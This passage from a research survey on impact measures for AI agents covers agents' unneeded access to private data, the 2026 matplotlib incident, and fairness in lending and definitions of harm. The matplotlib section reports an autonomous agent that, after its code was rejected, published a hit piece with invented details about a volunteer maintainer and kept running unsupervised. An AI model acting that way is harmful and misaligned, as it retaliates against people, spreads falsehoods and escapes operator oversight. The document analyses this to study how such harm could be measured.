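Other tests of unneeded reading use ordinary requests without pressure, and their results depend on how strictly the designers define need. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models access to private data in areas such as banking, health and travel. An agent asked to check a user's balance, for example, needs the function that returns the balance but not the one that returns past transactions. The models called almost exactly the functions they needed when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many when requests were vague.

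The researchers assigned the same minimal set of functions to the precise and vague versions of each request. This standard is strict, because somebody who asks vaguely about their finances may well want to see more than a balance. Zhang, Wan and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing between what a user's words literally require, what the user would prefer, and what an organisation's policy permits. Each would give a different N for the same log.

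In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) fixed N before testing any model, counting an item as necessary only if the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it. The ten agents read something unnecessary in 7% to 52% of the 1,182 cases, depending on the agent. These rates are much higher than those for plain requests in Lee and colleagues' study, but *PrivacyPeek* tested older models and often placed the private data in a neighbouring file or field rather than behind a separate tool. A privacy instruction reduced unneeded access in all five agents the researchers tried it on, but more than half of that access remained.

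*PrivacyPeek* also gives a practical reason to care about data that an agent has read but not revealed. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked a question designed to draw out a protected fact. Depending on the model, the agent had read something unnecessary and then disclosed a protected fact in its reply in 5% to 46% of cases. This stress test doesn't estimate how often leaks happen in normal use, but it shows that one more question can lead an agent to reveal what it has read. If people have a right not to have their records looked through, the reading already wrongs them, even if nothing leaks.

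The agent isn't always responsible for what it reads. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) applied contextual integrity to every step of 62 tasks for a fictional user called Emma. In one, she asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant looks up the meetings she will miss, and the calendar also returns her fertility appointments. Checking only the final messages revealed violations in 24% to 40% of scenarios, depending on the model, while checking every step revealed them in 82% to 94%.

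Many of these violations began with Emma including unnecessary information in her instructions, or with tools returning more than the agent needed. A penalty on R \ N would penalize the agent for every unneeded calendar entry, even if it had no way to ask for less. In that case, the penalty could discourage it from looking at the calendar at all, and a calendar tool that returns only meeting times would be a better remedy. The measured violation rate also depended on the method of judging. For GPT-4.1, a search for sensitive keywords found violations in 61% of scenarios, while a language model that considered the five parts of each flow found them in 92%.

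Even a complete log of what the agent reads does not show what the agent infers from it. *PrivacyPeek* includes a group of cases about facts that nobody has written down, such as a pregnancy that an agent could infer from a list of purchases. To cover that inference, whoever writes the rule must foresee it and treat the list as sensitive.

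## The matplotlib blog post: damage to reputation and trust

The medical agents often read private facts and told nobody. In February 2026, another AI agent collected public facts about a real person and used them in a blog post attacking him. Any damage was in what other people came to think of him, since the post didn't touch his files, money or property. An impact measure could register that damage only through variables for reputation or trust.

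### The rejected code and the article

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, described the incident in a series of posts beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. An agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the open-source platform OpenClaw, had proposed a change to make some of matplotlib's code faster. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), the agent submitted the change on 9 February, and Shambaugh rejected it two days later because matplotlib doesn't accept contributions from autonomous agents. He had also written up the task so that new programmers could learn how the project works.

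The agent then published an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent claimed that he had "lashed out" because its skill threatened him, and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's own account of the episode, explains the charge of hypocrisy by saying that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but rejected a 36% speed-up from the agent. Shambaugh said that the article ignored context and presented invented details as facts. The agent linked to the article in a comment on the rejected proposal, and Willison (2026) quoted the comment on his blog. The agent later published an apology but left the article online.

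About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article. He called the attack "ineffectual" in his first post and effective in his second. The following week, he wrote that his own account had so far succeeded in countering it.

### The operator's account

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. Shambaugh reported that the operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, blog frequently and answer comments by itself. A typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it in advance, although the statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably with a "not" missing. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared, and the operator didn't explain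 why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize".

Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the article eight hours in. This suggests that nobody was steering it continuously, but the operator could have sent it a message. A file describing the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line was added.

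How autonomous the agent was matters for assigning blame and for judging whether a penalty on the agent could have prevented the article, but it didn't change the article's effect on Shambaugh's readers.

### What changed

The agent added one article to the server, saving it in two directories to suit two publishing formats. Anyone comparing the files before and after could find it immediately.

The evidence about readers' beliefs is much weaker. The one-quarter figure is Shambaugh's estimate from the comments he happened to see. People who comment may differ from people who only read, and someone can side with the agent about matplotlib's policy without thinking worse of Shambaugh. Most readers had probably never heard of him, so the article may have given them a first impression rather than changed their opinion.

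A randomised survey could measure the effect. Researchers could show some people the agent's article, others Shambaugh's reply, others both and others neither, then ask what they thought of him. The group that saw neither would be an inaction baseline. Asking again a month later, after telling some participants that the agent had withdrawn the article, would show how much of the effect lasted.

The article may also have reduced maintainers' trust in contributors. The agent had submitted code to SymPy, another Python project, and someone on SymPy's mailing list objected that in such cases "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed changing SymPy's policy two days after the article appeared, but SymPy hadn't adopted the change by 7 May. This shows concern among some contributors, but it doesn't isolate the article's effect, because SymPy's contributors had already discussed the growing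 number of AI-generated proposals in October 2025 and matplotlib already banned autonomous agents.

In a March interview with Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said he was more excited about volunteering than before. To measure trust more widely, researchers could survey maintainers regularly and record how long newcomers wait for a review and how often maintainers accept their code. Comparing these results with those from similar projects that the agent never contacted would help separate the article's effect from the general increase in poor AI contributions.

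### Deleting the page

Suppose the agent had deleted both copies of the article after a week. Let the state consist of the number of articles on its site and readers' average opinion of Shambaugh, rated from 0 to 10. The opinion scores are invented for illustration.

| Moment | Articles about Shambaugh | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | 6.0 |
| After a week online | 1 | 5.2 |
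| After deletion | 0 | 5.2 |

If the penalty is the difference between the server's starting and final states, it is 0 once the article is deleted, the same as if the agent had never published anything. Readers' opinion is still 0.8 points lower, because deleting the article doesn't make them forget it. Deletion may still be valuable because it prevents new people from reading the article.

Calculating the penalty at every step would help only a little. If the baseline were the starting state, the agent would incur a penalty for each hour that the page was online, so an article that nobody read for a year would incur a larger penalty than one that a million people read in an afternoon. With a stepwise baseline, the agent would incur one penalty for publishing the article and another for deleting it, but it would also be penalized for publishing and deleting something harmless, such as a cake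 recipe.

In practice, restoring the server would also take more than deleting a page. The comment linking to the article was on matplotlib's pages, other sites had quoted both, and the agent's version-control software keeps old copies. Shambaugh asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, to preserve the account as a public record. A penalty on the final server state would have encouraged the agent to destroy evidence that Shambaugh wanted to keep.

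A log of the agent's actions would record that it published the article, but the office-task checker that counts unauthorised writes might have passed the article, because the operator had told the agent to blog. In an analysis of legal liability, *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) makes the related point that the operator had authorised the agent to communicate in public, but apparently no human had reviewed this particular message.

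### Relative reachability and AUP

If the state contained only the current files, relative reachability without discounting would give the article a penalty of 0 even while it was online, because the agent could delete it at any time and every state would remain reachable. If the state also included the permanent version history, publishing the article would be irreversible, but so would any edit, even one as minor as correcting a comma.

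Adding readers' opinions changes the result. Take one reader whose opinion of Shambaugh is either high or low, and let q be the highest probability with which the agent could restore a high opinion after lowering it. The penalty for lowering it is then

½ · (1 − q).

The penalty is 0 if the agent could certainly win the reader back, and 0.3 if q = 0.4. As with the colleague's trust in the office example, the penalty is the same whether or not the agent actually tries. It would also be hard to estimate q, because the agent doesn't know who read the article and can't contact most of its readers.

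Attainable utility preservation (AUP) would need different variables. If the agent's auxiliary goals were to publish posts and get code accepted by other projects, the article would leave both about as attainable as before unless people reacted. The agent eventually stopped being active on GitHub, but it kept running for six days after the article appeared, so a simulation of only the next few hours would have missed the end of its GitHub activity.

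AUP might also have penalised a successful attack more than a failed one. Suppose the agent had no chance of getting later proposals into matplotlib, and intimidating Shambaugh would have raised that chance to 0.5. If AUP included that goal, it would add 0.5 to the penalty, before scaling, for a successful attack and nothing for a failed one. Shambaugh's reputation could suffer equally in both cases.

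To register the harm to him, a designer would have to add values for what he can achieve, such as getting his next job. He worried that an employer's chatbot might find the article and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite. To register the loss of trust, the designer could add a value for a newcomer's chance of getting a fair review. These values would respond to the right kind of harm, but nobody has measured how the article affected his job prospects or newcomers' chances.

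### Simulated readers

Surveying readers is too slow a way for an agent to predict what will happen if it publishes something, so a designer might simulate the readers instead. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 25 characters controlled by language models in a small artificial world for 12 simulated hours. After each conversation, both characters reported how the strength of their relationship had changed. Their emotions faded by half every two hours, but the relationships persisted, so an insult could still affect a relationship after the anger had passed.

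A designer could run such a world twice, with and without the article, and compare what the characters thought of its target. Reputation would then be part of both the state and the baseline. But real readers might react differently from simulated ones. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can reduce the diversity of human responses and exaggerate or understate effects. If a quarter of real readers sided with the agent but every simulated reader sided with Shambaugh, the simulation would miss the damage.

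### Scores from a model acting as judge

A language model could also grade the interaction. For *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created 90 social situations, such as selling a chair or persuading a friend to confess, in which two characters pursue private goals. GPT-4 then scored each character on seven scales, three of which concern harms without a physical trace. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores when models played the characters, where 1 would be perfect.

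| Scale | Range | Meaning of 0 | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | No change | 0.56 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Nothing disclosed | 0.22 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | No violation found | 0.33 |

GPT-4 was often more lenient than people on secrets and social rules, the two scales with the lowest correlations. The models' average scores on both scales were between −0.07 and −0.14. With so few violations, the correlations may depend on a small number of cases. The human annotators also agreed only moderately with one another.

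Only the relationship scale measures a change from an earlier state, and it covers the scored character's own relationships and reputation. A low score for Rathbun could therefore mean that it had damaged its own standing. Scoring Shambaugh would come closer to measuring impact, but most of the people whose opinions mattered were outside the conversation. The secret scale would probably miss the attack, because Rathbun used public information.

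Researchers still use these scales, and their results show that improving one score can worsen another. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, rewarded a model for achieving its goal, learning new information and maintaining relationships. Its average relationship score was 3.81, compared with 3.08 for a model that had only learned to imitate example conversations, but its average secret score was lower, at −0.61 against −0.09. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) reports an unweighted average of all seven scores, which can hide such losses. An agent that lost five points for breaking social rules and gained five for achieving its goal would have the same average as before.

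Newer tests of agreement between models and people give mixed results. Yu and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 to 0.87 between GPT-4o's scores and people's, but only for how well the characters achieved their goals. For the best model, GPT-4o's average score was 7.81 and people's was 5.89. Fu and colleagues, who used a similar social-rule scale, reported agreement of 0.825 (where 1 is perfect), but this figure pools several scales and doesn't measure how well the judges assessed rule-breaking.

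Two tests from autumn 2026 suggest that model judges are more reliable on specific questions than on overall ones. In *LUDIUS* (2026), which tests robots' social behaviour in everyday situations, a model judge agreed with the majority of three people on about 90% of specific checklist items, about as well as the people agreed with one another. *SocialArena* (2026) asked judges for an overall preference. Individual people matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time, and every model judge did substantially worse. A judge might therefore be more reliable if asked whether the matplotlib article attributes a motive to Shambaugh without evidence than if asked how much it harms his reputation.

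The judge also needs to be given the rules that apply. *SocialGym* (2026) used the SOTOPIA scales to score 4,588 games between language models, and the social-rule score was 0 almost everywhere because deception was an accepted part of play. A judge that treated the matplotlib dispute as a game could excuse invented claims that would be a serious violation in a newspaper.

### Deserved criticism

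Even a perfect measure of reputation would not show whether somebody deserved to lose it. In the matplotlib incident, for example, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He pointed this out, the site admitted that AI had fabricated them, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw the criticism that followed as showing how reputation keeps people honest. If the site's reputation fell as much as his own had, a penalty based on the size of the change would be the same for his correction as for the agent's attack.

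Shambaugh told Weiss that he didn't consider the attack libellous, and that some of its damaging claims were technically true but would have reflected badly on him only if he had rejected a person. He also said that people should be free to write this kind of criticism. A system trained to avoid lowering anyone's reputation could not report a maintainer who really did reject contributors because of their nationality.

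A designer could instead penalise only changes that make readers' beliefs less accurate, as in the experiment with the house seller. Readers who concluded that Shambaugh had rejected the code because an AI agent wrote it would be correct, but they would be wrong if they also concluded that matplotlib would have accepted the same code from a person. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth including. But the article's central claim was that Shambaugh felt threatened, and nobody else can check what he felt.

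## Loan decisions: discrimination and the distribution of harm

The article about Shambaugh targeted one person, so a measure of his reputation could in principle detect the damage. Discrimination is harder to detect from one person's outcome. A bank that refuses a qualified applicant doesn't take away anything she had, and a bank with little money has to refuse most people. Somebody has to compare her with the other applicants to learn whether the bank refused her because of her ethnic group.

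### Ten applicants and four loans

In a constructed example, ten equally qualified people apply to a bank that has money for four loans. Five belong to group A and five to group B, and an AI system makes the decisions. Let xᵢ be 1 if applicant i gets a loan and 0 if not. The baseline bᵢ is 0 for everyone, because no money goes out if the system does nothing. Adding up the changes gives

d = Σᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|.

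| | Two loans to each group | Four loans to group A |
|---|---|---|
| Total deviation, d | 4 | 4 |
| Approval rate in group A | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Approval rate in group B | 2/5 | 0 |
| Gap between the rates | 0 | 0.8 |

Any penalty calculated from d is the same for both policies. Squaring the changes makes no difference, because each change is either 0 or 1. The state may well include every applicant's group and result, in the bank's records, but the sum discards this information.

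Each refusal adds |0 − 0| = 0 to the total, because refusing someone has the same result as doing nothing. The bank could turn down every member of group B for years without raising the penalty. Only the loans count as impact, so a large enough multiplier on the penalty would stop the system from lending at all. That would also reduce the gap in approval rates to 0, so we can't use the gap alone to tell fair lending from no lending.

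A designer can subtract a penalty for the gap from the bank's profit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, gave an objective of this kind:

U − λ · Φ(rate_A − rate_B)

U is the bank's expected profit and Φ is a function that grows as the two approval rates move apart, such as the absolute value of their difference. With λ = 0 the bank pursues profit alone, and as λ increases its policy approaches equal rates. This formula looks almost the same as the general one for an impact measure, but its second term compares two groups with each other instead of an outcome with a baseline.

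### When the baseline is unjust

Suppose the bank already has an older program that gives all four loans to group A, and that this program keeps running if the new system does nothing. The inaction baseline is then the discriminatory policy. If the new system makes the same decisions, d = 0. If it instead gives two loans to each group, at least two members of group A lose loans and two members of group B gain them, so ending the discrimination incurs a penalty of at least 4.

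Counting only losses would halve this penalty but not remove it. With four loans to give, the bank can't approve anyone in group B without refusing someone in group A who would otherwise have been approved. If it had money for eight loans, it could keep the original four and add four for group B. The new system could then end the discrimination with no penalty on losses, but only because nobody in group A would lose a loan.

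Making the approval gap a variable in the state doesn't solve the problem either, if the measure treats it like any other variable. The gap was 0.8 under the old program and is 0 under the new policy, so the measure counts closing it as a change of 0.8. To penalise discrimination, the designer has to compare the gap with 0, whatever the bank did before. Amodei and colleagues' assumption that people have mostly arranged their surroundings as they like them fails here, because group B's members did not set the bank's lending policy.

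### Equal approval rates can still do harm

A loan helps a borrower who repays it and can hurt one who can't. Liu and colleagues therefore measured impact by the change in a group's average credit score after one round of lending:

Δμ = Σₓ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in that borrower's score. If Δμ is negative, the policy does "active harm" to the group.

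They tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850, and compared black with white non-Hispanic people. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the lending was simulated. Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and that defaulting lowered it by 150. A borrower who repays with probability ρ can then expect a change of

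75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive if ρ is above two thirds. The bank needs better odds. In one setting a default cost it four times what a repaid loan earned, so it profited only from borrowers with ρ above 80%. In another setting a default cost ten times as much, and the threshold was about 91%.

The bank maximised its profit under three rules. The first had no fairness requirement. The second, demographic parity, required equal approval rates for the two groups. The third, equal opportunity, required the two groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay.

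When a default cost four times as much, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. The other two rules did not, and they had similar effects on that group. Black people made up 18% of the simulated population, so the bank's profit depended mostly on white applicants, and the bank chose a shared approval rate that suited them. To match that rate, the bank lent to many black applicants who were likely to default. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent less to everyone, and none of the three rules lowered the black group's average score.

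Pursuing profit alone did no active harm because anyone the bank could profit from had at least an 80% chance of repaying, and could therefore expect a higher score. But a bank can avoid active harm by lending to hardly anyone in a group, so this doesn't make profit a good guide to fairness. Liu and colleagues proved that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the bank underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay, the fairness rules are less likely to do harm, because the bank starts out lending that group too little.

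As an alternative, they suggested using the social variable directly, by choosing the loans that most raise the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This requires an accurate model of how loans affect people's scores.

### What a refusal costs

The model assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, which is also why refusals carried no penalty in the loan example. Suppose each of the ten applicants has a 90% chance of repaying, so that a loan raises a score by 52.5 points on average. Splitting the four loans evenly between the groups raises both groups' averages by 21 points. Giving all four to group A raises its average by 42 points and leaves group B's unchanged, so group B suffers no active harm by the definition above.

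Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and said that the harm of denied opportunity shows up in their model as a widening gap between the groups, which here grows by 42 points. They also described a simple change to the model that lets refusals affect applicants' scores. If each refusal lowers an applicant's score by five points, for example, the discriminatory policy lowers group B's average by five, while the even split raises both averages by 18. The designer then has to estimate what refused applicants lose, and a bank never finds out whether they would have repaid.

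An average can also hide harm to individuals. If two borrowers' credit scores each rise by 75 points and a third borrower's falls by 150, the average is unchanged, although the third may now be unable to rent a flat. Liu and colleagues left individual outcomes for later research.

### Following the effects for longer

Liu and colleagues modelled a single round of lending, but a bank's decisions also affect who applies next and with what score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of cases in which acting on a prediction changes the thing predicted, includes their model as one such case. It cites findings that a model trained to be fair can become unfair after deployment because the population has changed. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated lending with synthetic data and concluded that lenders may need to readjust their fairness rules periodically rather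 than intervene once. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites an economic model in which fixed fairness rules have unintended long-run effects as loan demand and the mix of applicants respond to the lender's policy.

Some researchers have tried to control the delayed effects directly. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a training algorithm called ELF and proved that its probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects is below a limit the user chooses. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods of this kind first learn from historical data, then estimate the delayed impact from what happened later and use the estimate as a reward signal. This is close to an impact measure that includes a social variable. Its main weakness is that the later data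 arrive only after the first decisions have affected people.

### Who received loans before

Suppose the bank gave four loans to group A last year and none to group B, and has four more to give this year. An even split would be fair judged on this year alone, but it would leave group A with six loans and group B with two over both years. Giving all four to group B would bring the totals to four each.

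In *Remembering to Be Fair*, the source of the doughnut and vaccine examples, Alamdari and colleagues set out a general way to score such histories. One function rates how well each person or group has done, given everything that has happened so far. Another combines these ratings into a fairness score. A designer uses a filter to set when the score is calculated, which might be after every decision, once a year or only at the end.

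Standard methods for training an agent assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. Fairness that depends on history breaks this assumption, known as the Markov property. Alamdari and colleagues restored it by adding a memory m to the state, with a rule for updating it:

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here aₜ is the latest action and sₜ₊₁ is the state it led to. For the bank, m could be the number of loans each group has received, and μ would add one to a group's count after each approval. They proved that a finite memory can do this exactly when the ratings have a limited number of possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute them. A running total with no upper limit doesn't meet these conditions, but a bank that makes a known number of loans can still keep a running total.

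The memory must record which group benefited, not only the size of each year's approval gap. Otherwise, giving every loan to group A two years running would leave the bank with the same record, 0.8 and 0.8, as favouring group A one year and group B the next.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation adapted from Liu and colleagues' model. At each step, the bank chose one applicant. Each borrower's credit score represented their probability of repaying, and it rose by 0.1 if they repaid and fell by 0.1 if they defaulted. The fairness score was the negative of the difference between the numbers of loans made to the two groups. The bank also had to make a profit of at least 10%.

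Every trained version reached the profit target. FairQCM was the fairest. This algorithm learns more from each experience by also calculating what the reward would have been with a different tally in memory. A neural network that had to learn its own summary of the past was fairer than some versions with an explicit tally. The test shows that an agent can learn to use such a memory and still make the required profit. It doesn't settle what the memory should be compared with. The score favours equal numbers of loans even if one group has ten times as many applicants.

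How long the bank should remember past loans is also a moral question. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* proposes giving older events less weight, which keeps the memory from growing without limit. If last year's loans count half, group A's four loans count as two, and group B still has none. The fair division of this year's four loans is then one to group A and three to group B, which brings both totals to three. With a full memory, all four would go to group B, and with no memory, each group would get two.

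Members of group A could object that they did not get last year's loans themselves. A tally kept for each person would start at zero for every new applicant and give no reason to favour group B. The mathematics works equally well for a tally by person or by group, and the choice between them depends on whether the bank owes fairness to individuals or to groups.

### Averages, minimums and losses

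A designer who wants a penalty to reflect effects on several people must decide how to combine them. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, which the kitchen experiments on false beliefs later built on, compared three ways of calculating an agent's bonus for leaving others in a good position. If V(s₀) is the value of the starting state for one of them and V(s′) is the value of the state the agent leaves behind, the bonus can be

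- the average of V(s′) over everyone,
- the lowest V(s′), or
- the average of min(V(s′), V(s₀)), which counts losses but ignores gains.

They illustrated the difference with six agents who take turns playing with a doll. Each enters a room by its own door, and the first has to decide where to leave the doll. When the bonus used the average, the first agent left the doll near most of the others. When it used the minimum, the agent chose the best spot for whoever had the furthest to walk. When it counted only losses, the agent left the doll where it had found it, because moving the doll would have made things worse for one of the others. Without any bonus, the agent took the doll away.

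Under the third rule, one agent's convenient starting position prevented a change that would have helped most of the others. The same thing happens with the loans if the starting state is the old policy of lending only to group A. If a loan is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, continuing the old policy produces an average bonus of 0.4. Switching to an even split produces only 0.2, because the bonus drops the two members of group A who lost their loans without adding the two members of group B who gained them.

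The minimum might seem to be the obvious remedy, since it protects whoever is worst off. But six applicants get nothing under either policy, so the minimum is 0 both times. The product of everyone's values is also 0 both times. These rules detect the discrimination only if the designer first averages within each group:

| Rule | Ten people: even split | Ten people: all to A | Two group averages: even split | Two group averages: all to A |
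|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

*Be Considerate* allows for this, because V can combine several agents' values. But the designer would have to choose the groups, and a bank that treated groups A and B equally overall could still refuse every woman in group B.

An agent can also give different people different weights, which Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients. In one experiment, agent 2 had a garden on the shortest path to the exit and lost 20 points if anyone walked through it. The first agent crossed the garden when it gave agent 2 a weight of 0 and walked around it when the weight was 1. When the weight was 10, it spent 50 points building a fence, which also forced a third agent to take the long way. In another experiment, raising the weight too far lowered the average reward of the two agents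 involved, because the first did a lot of work for a small benefit to the second.

A weight meant to protect a group can have the opposite effect when a designer combines it with a minimum. The first version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each agent's value by its weight and then takes the lowest result. Suppose groups A and B both have an average of 0.4 and the designer gives B a weight of 2 to protect it. The weighted values are 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, so the minimum depends on A, and the bank could take some loans away from B without changing its bonus. In the paper's environments, each step subtracts a point, so the values are negative and a larger weight makes an agent more likely to determine the minimum, as intended.

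The 2022 experiments also included a kind of unfairness that no way of combining values would fix by itself. In a simulated kitchen, cooking left traces of peanut. An agent that imagined itself as the next cook wiped the kitchen clean, but the next cook had an allergy and couldn't use it. An agent that used the next cook's own values also disinfected it. Similarly, a tall agent that assumed the next cook would be like itself left the salt on a high shelf, so a shorter cook needed an extra step. Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability have the same problem with anyone whose needs differ from the agent's.

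Alamdari and colleagues acknowledged a problem with estimating other people's values. Different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. If one applicant's loan counts as 1 and another's as 100, the average will favour the second applicant for no good reason.

### Protecting the person with the fewest options

Heitzig and Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoided this by measuring everyone's power on one scale, the effective number of goals they can reach. If Xₕ is that number for person h, their AI system tries to keep the following total low:

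Σₕ 1/Xₕ

A second option reduces a person's contribution from 1 to 1/2, while a tenth reduces it only from 1/9 to 1/10, so the system gains most by helping people who have few options. The formula also protects people from losing their last choice. Two people with two options each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the system leaves one of them with a single option, that person contributes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however many options the other person gains. With three people, this protection can fail because large enough gains for two of them could outweigh the third person's loss. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham showed that a stronger aversion to inequality makes the protection hold against gains by more people.

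This is a strong form of equality between individuals, but it doesn't detect the discrimination in the loan example. If everyone has two options without a loan and four with one, the total is 4 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/2 = 4 under both policies. Heitzig and Potham require their measure to be anonymous, meaning it depends on how many people have each amount of power, not on who they are. Each policy leaves four people with four options and six with two, so every anonymous measure gives the same result for both.

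The result changes if the groups start out unequal. Suppose that members of group A have four options without a loan and eight with one, while members of group B still have two without and four with. The total is then 3.25 if all the loans go to group A, 3 if the bank splits them evenly and 2.75 if they all go to group B. The measure now ranks lending only to group B as best, because its members have fewer options. If they had started with more options than group A, it would have ranked refusing them all as best. The measure responds to disadvantage, which often accompanies discrimination but is not the same as it.

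Nobody has tested how well this works with several people. In all five training runs of the 2025 experiment, a robot in a gridworld learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way, but it was helping only one person. The 2026 paper has no experiments, but it suggests an alternative that also counts what groups can achieve collectively. This alternative could distinguish the two lending policies if somebody specified what groups A and B might want to achieve.

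### Harm as falling below a default

All these rules need something to compare an outcome with, and the past has turned out to be a poor choice when the past was unjust. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, defined harm by comparison with a default, which can be what a person ought to have. An action harms someone if

1. the outcome is worse for them than the default, and
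2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses a definition of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed while changing the action. Beckers and colleagues explained why with an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died without it. To identify the heart attack as the cause, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and consider what would have happened without the heart attack.

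The same pattern can occur in bank lending. Suppose a bank's new system refuses a woman from group B a loan, and the old program would have refused her if the new system had done nothing. An impact measure with an inaction baseline gives the refusal a penalty of 0 because she is refused either way. But the old program never handled her application. Holding that fact fixed, she would have received the loan if the new system had approved her, so its refusal caused her to go without. The causal definition therefore captures a harm that the inaction baseline misses.

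Whether the refusal harmed her depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues discussed a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no claim to them, so the default is that he doesn't get them, and Batman hasn't harmed him. If the default for the bank's applicants is also no loan, nobody is harmed in either split. If the default is that every qualified applicant gets a loan, all six refused applicants are harmed in both. Neither default distinguishes discrimination from a shortage of money.

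A default for each person's chance of a loan does separate them. With four loans for ten equally qualified people, a fair chance is 0.4. Suppose the bank chooses at random within each group. An even split gives everyone a chance of 0.4, and nobody falls below the default. Giving all four loans to group A gives its members a chance of 0.8 and group B's members a chance of 0. A simple penalty adds up how far people fall short:

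Σᵢ max(0.4 − chanceᵢ, 0)

This measure is 0 for the even split and 5 × 0.4 = 2 for the discriminatory policy. It counts all five members of group B, including those who would have lost a fair draw. It also no longer penalizes switching from the old policy to an even split, because the chances of group A's members fall from 0.8 to 0.4, which is not below the default.

The penalty still adds up harms across people. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the definition from whether someone is harmed to how much. It starts by summing harms across people too, but raises the problem of forced organ donation, in which harming one person could save several others. It also sketches a way to account for fairness between groups.

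### Who sets the default

The obvious objection is that the moral judgement now lies entirely in the choice of default. Suppose the designer had instead used people's chances under the old policy, which were 0.8 in group A and 0 in group B. The same formula would then reverse the two results. Continuing to discriminate would carry a penalty of 0, and switching to an even split would leave each member of group A 0.4 below the default, for a penalty of 2.

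Such a default isn't far-fetched, since Beckers and colleagues let custom set the default in some cases. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, they find it plausible that withholding the clubs harms him. They also hold that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Members of group A could similarly argue that they had come to rely on easy loans.

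Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. People disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed the patient, and under the definition, they disagree because they assume different defaults. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, because many considerations can bear on the choice. Their approach is a convincing way to analyse disputes, since a bank and a refused applicant can use the definition to find out whether they disagree about what happened or about what she was entitled to.

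It is less useful to someone training a lending system, who must set a number for the penalty before any dispute arises. But the designer of an ordinary impact measure faces the same choice. Using the old program's decisions as the baseline treats group B as entitled to nothing, even if the designer chose that baseline only because it was easy to compute.

Changing the kind of default doesn't avoid the problem. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares what a person did with a default action instead of comparing the outcome with a default level of well-being. It also argues that Beckers and colleagues' definition counts some harmless actions as harms. Beckers and colleagues object that if following clinical guidelines is the default action, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare and terrible allergic reaction has done no harm. Similarly, a lending system that followed a discriminatory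 manual would count as doing no harm if following the manual were the default action.

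## Recommender systems: changes in what people want

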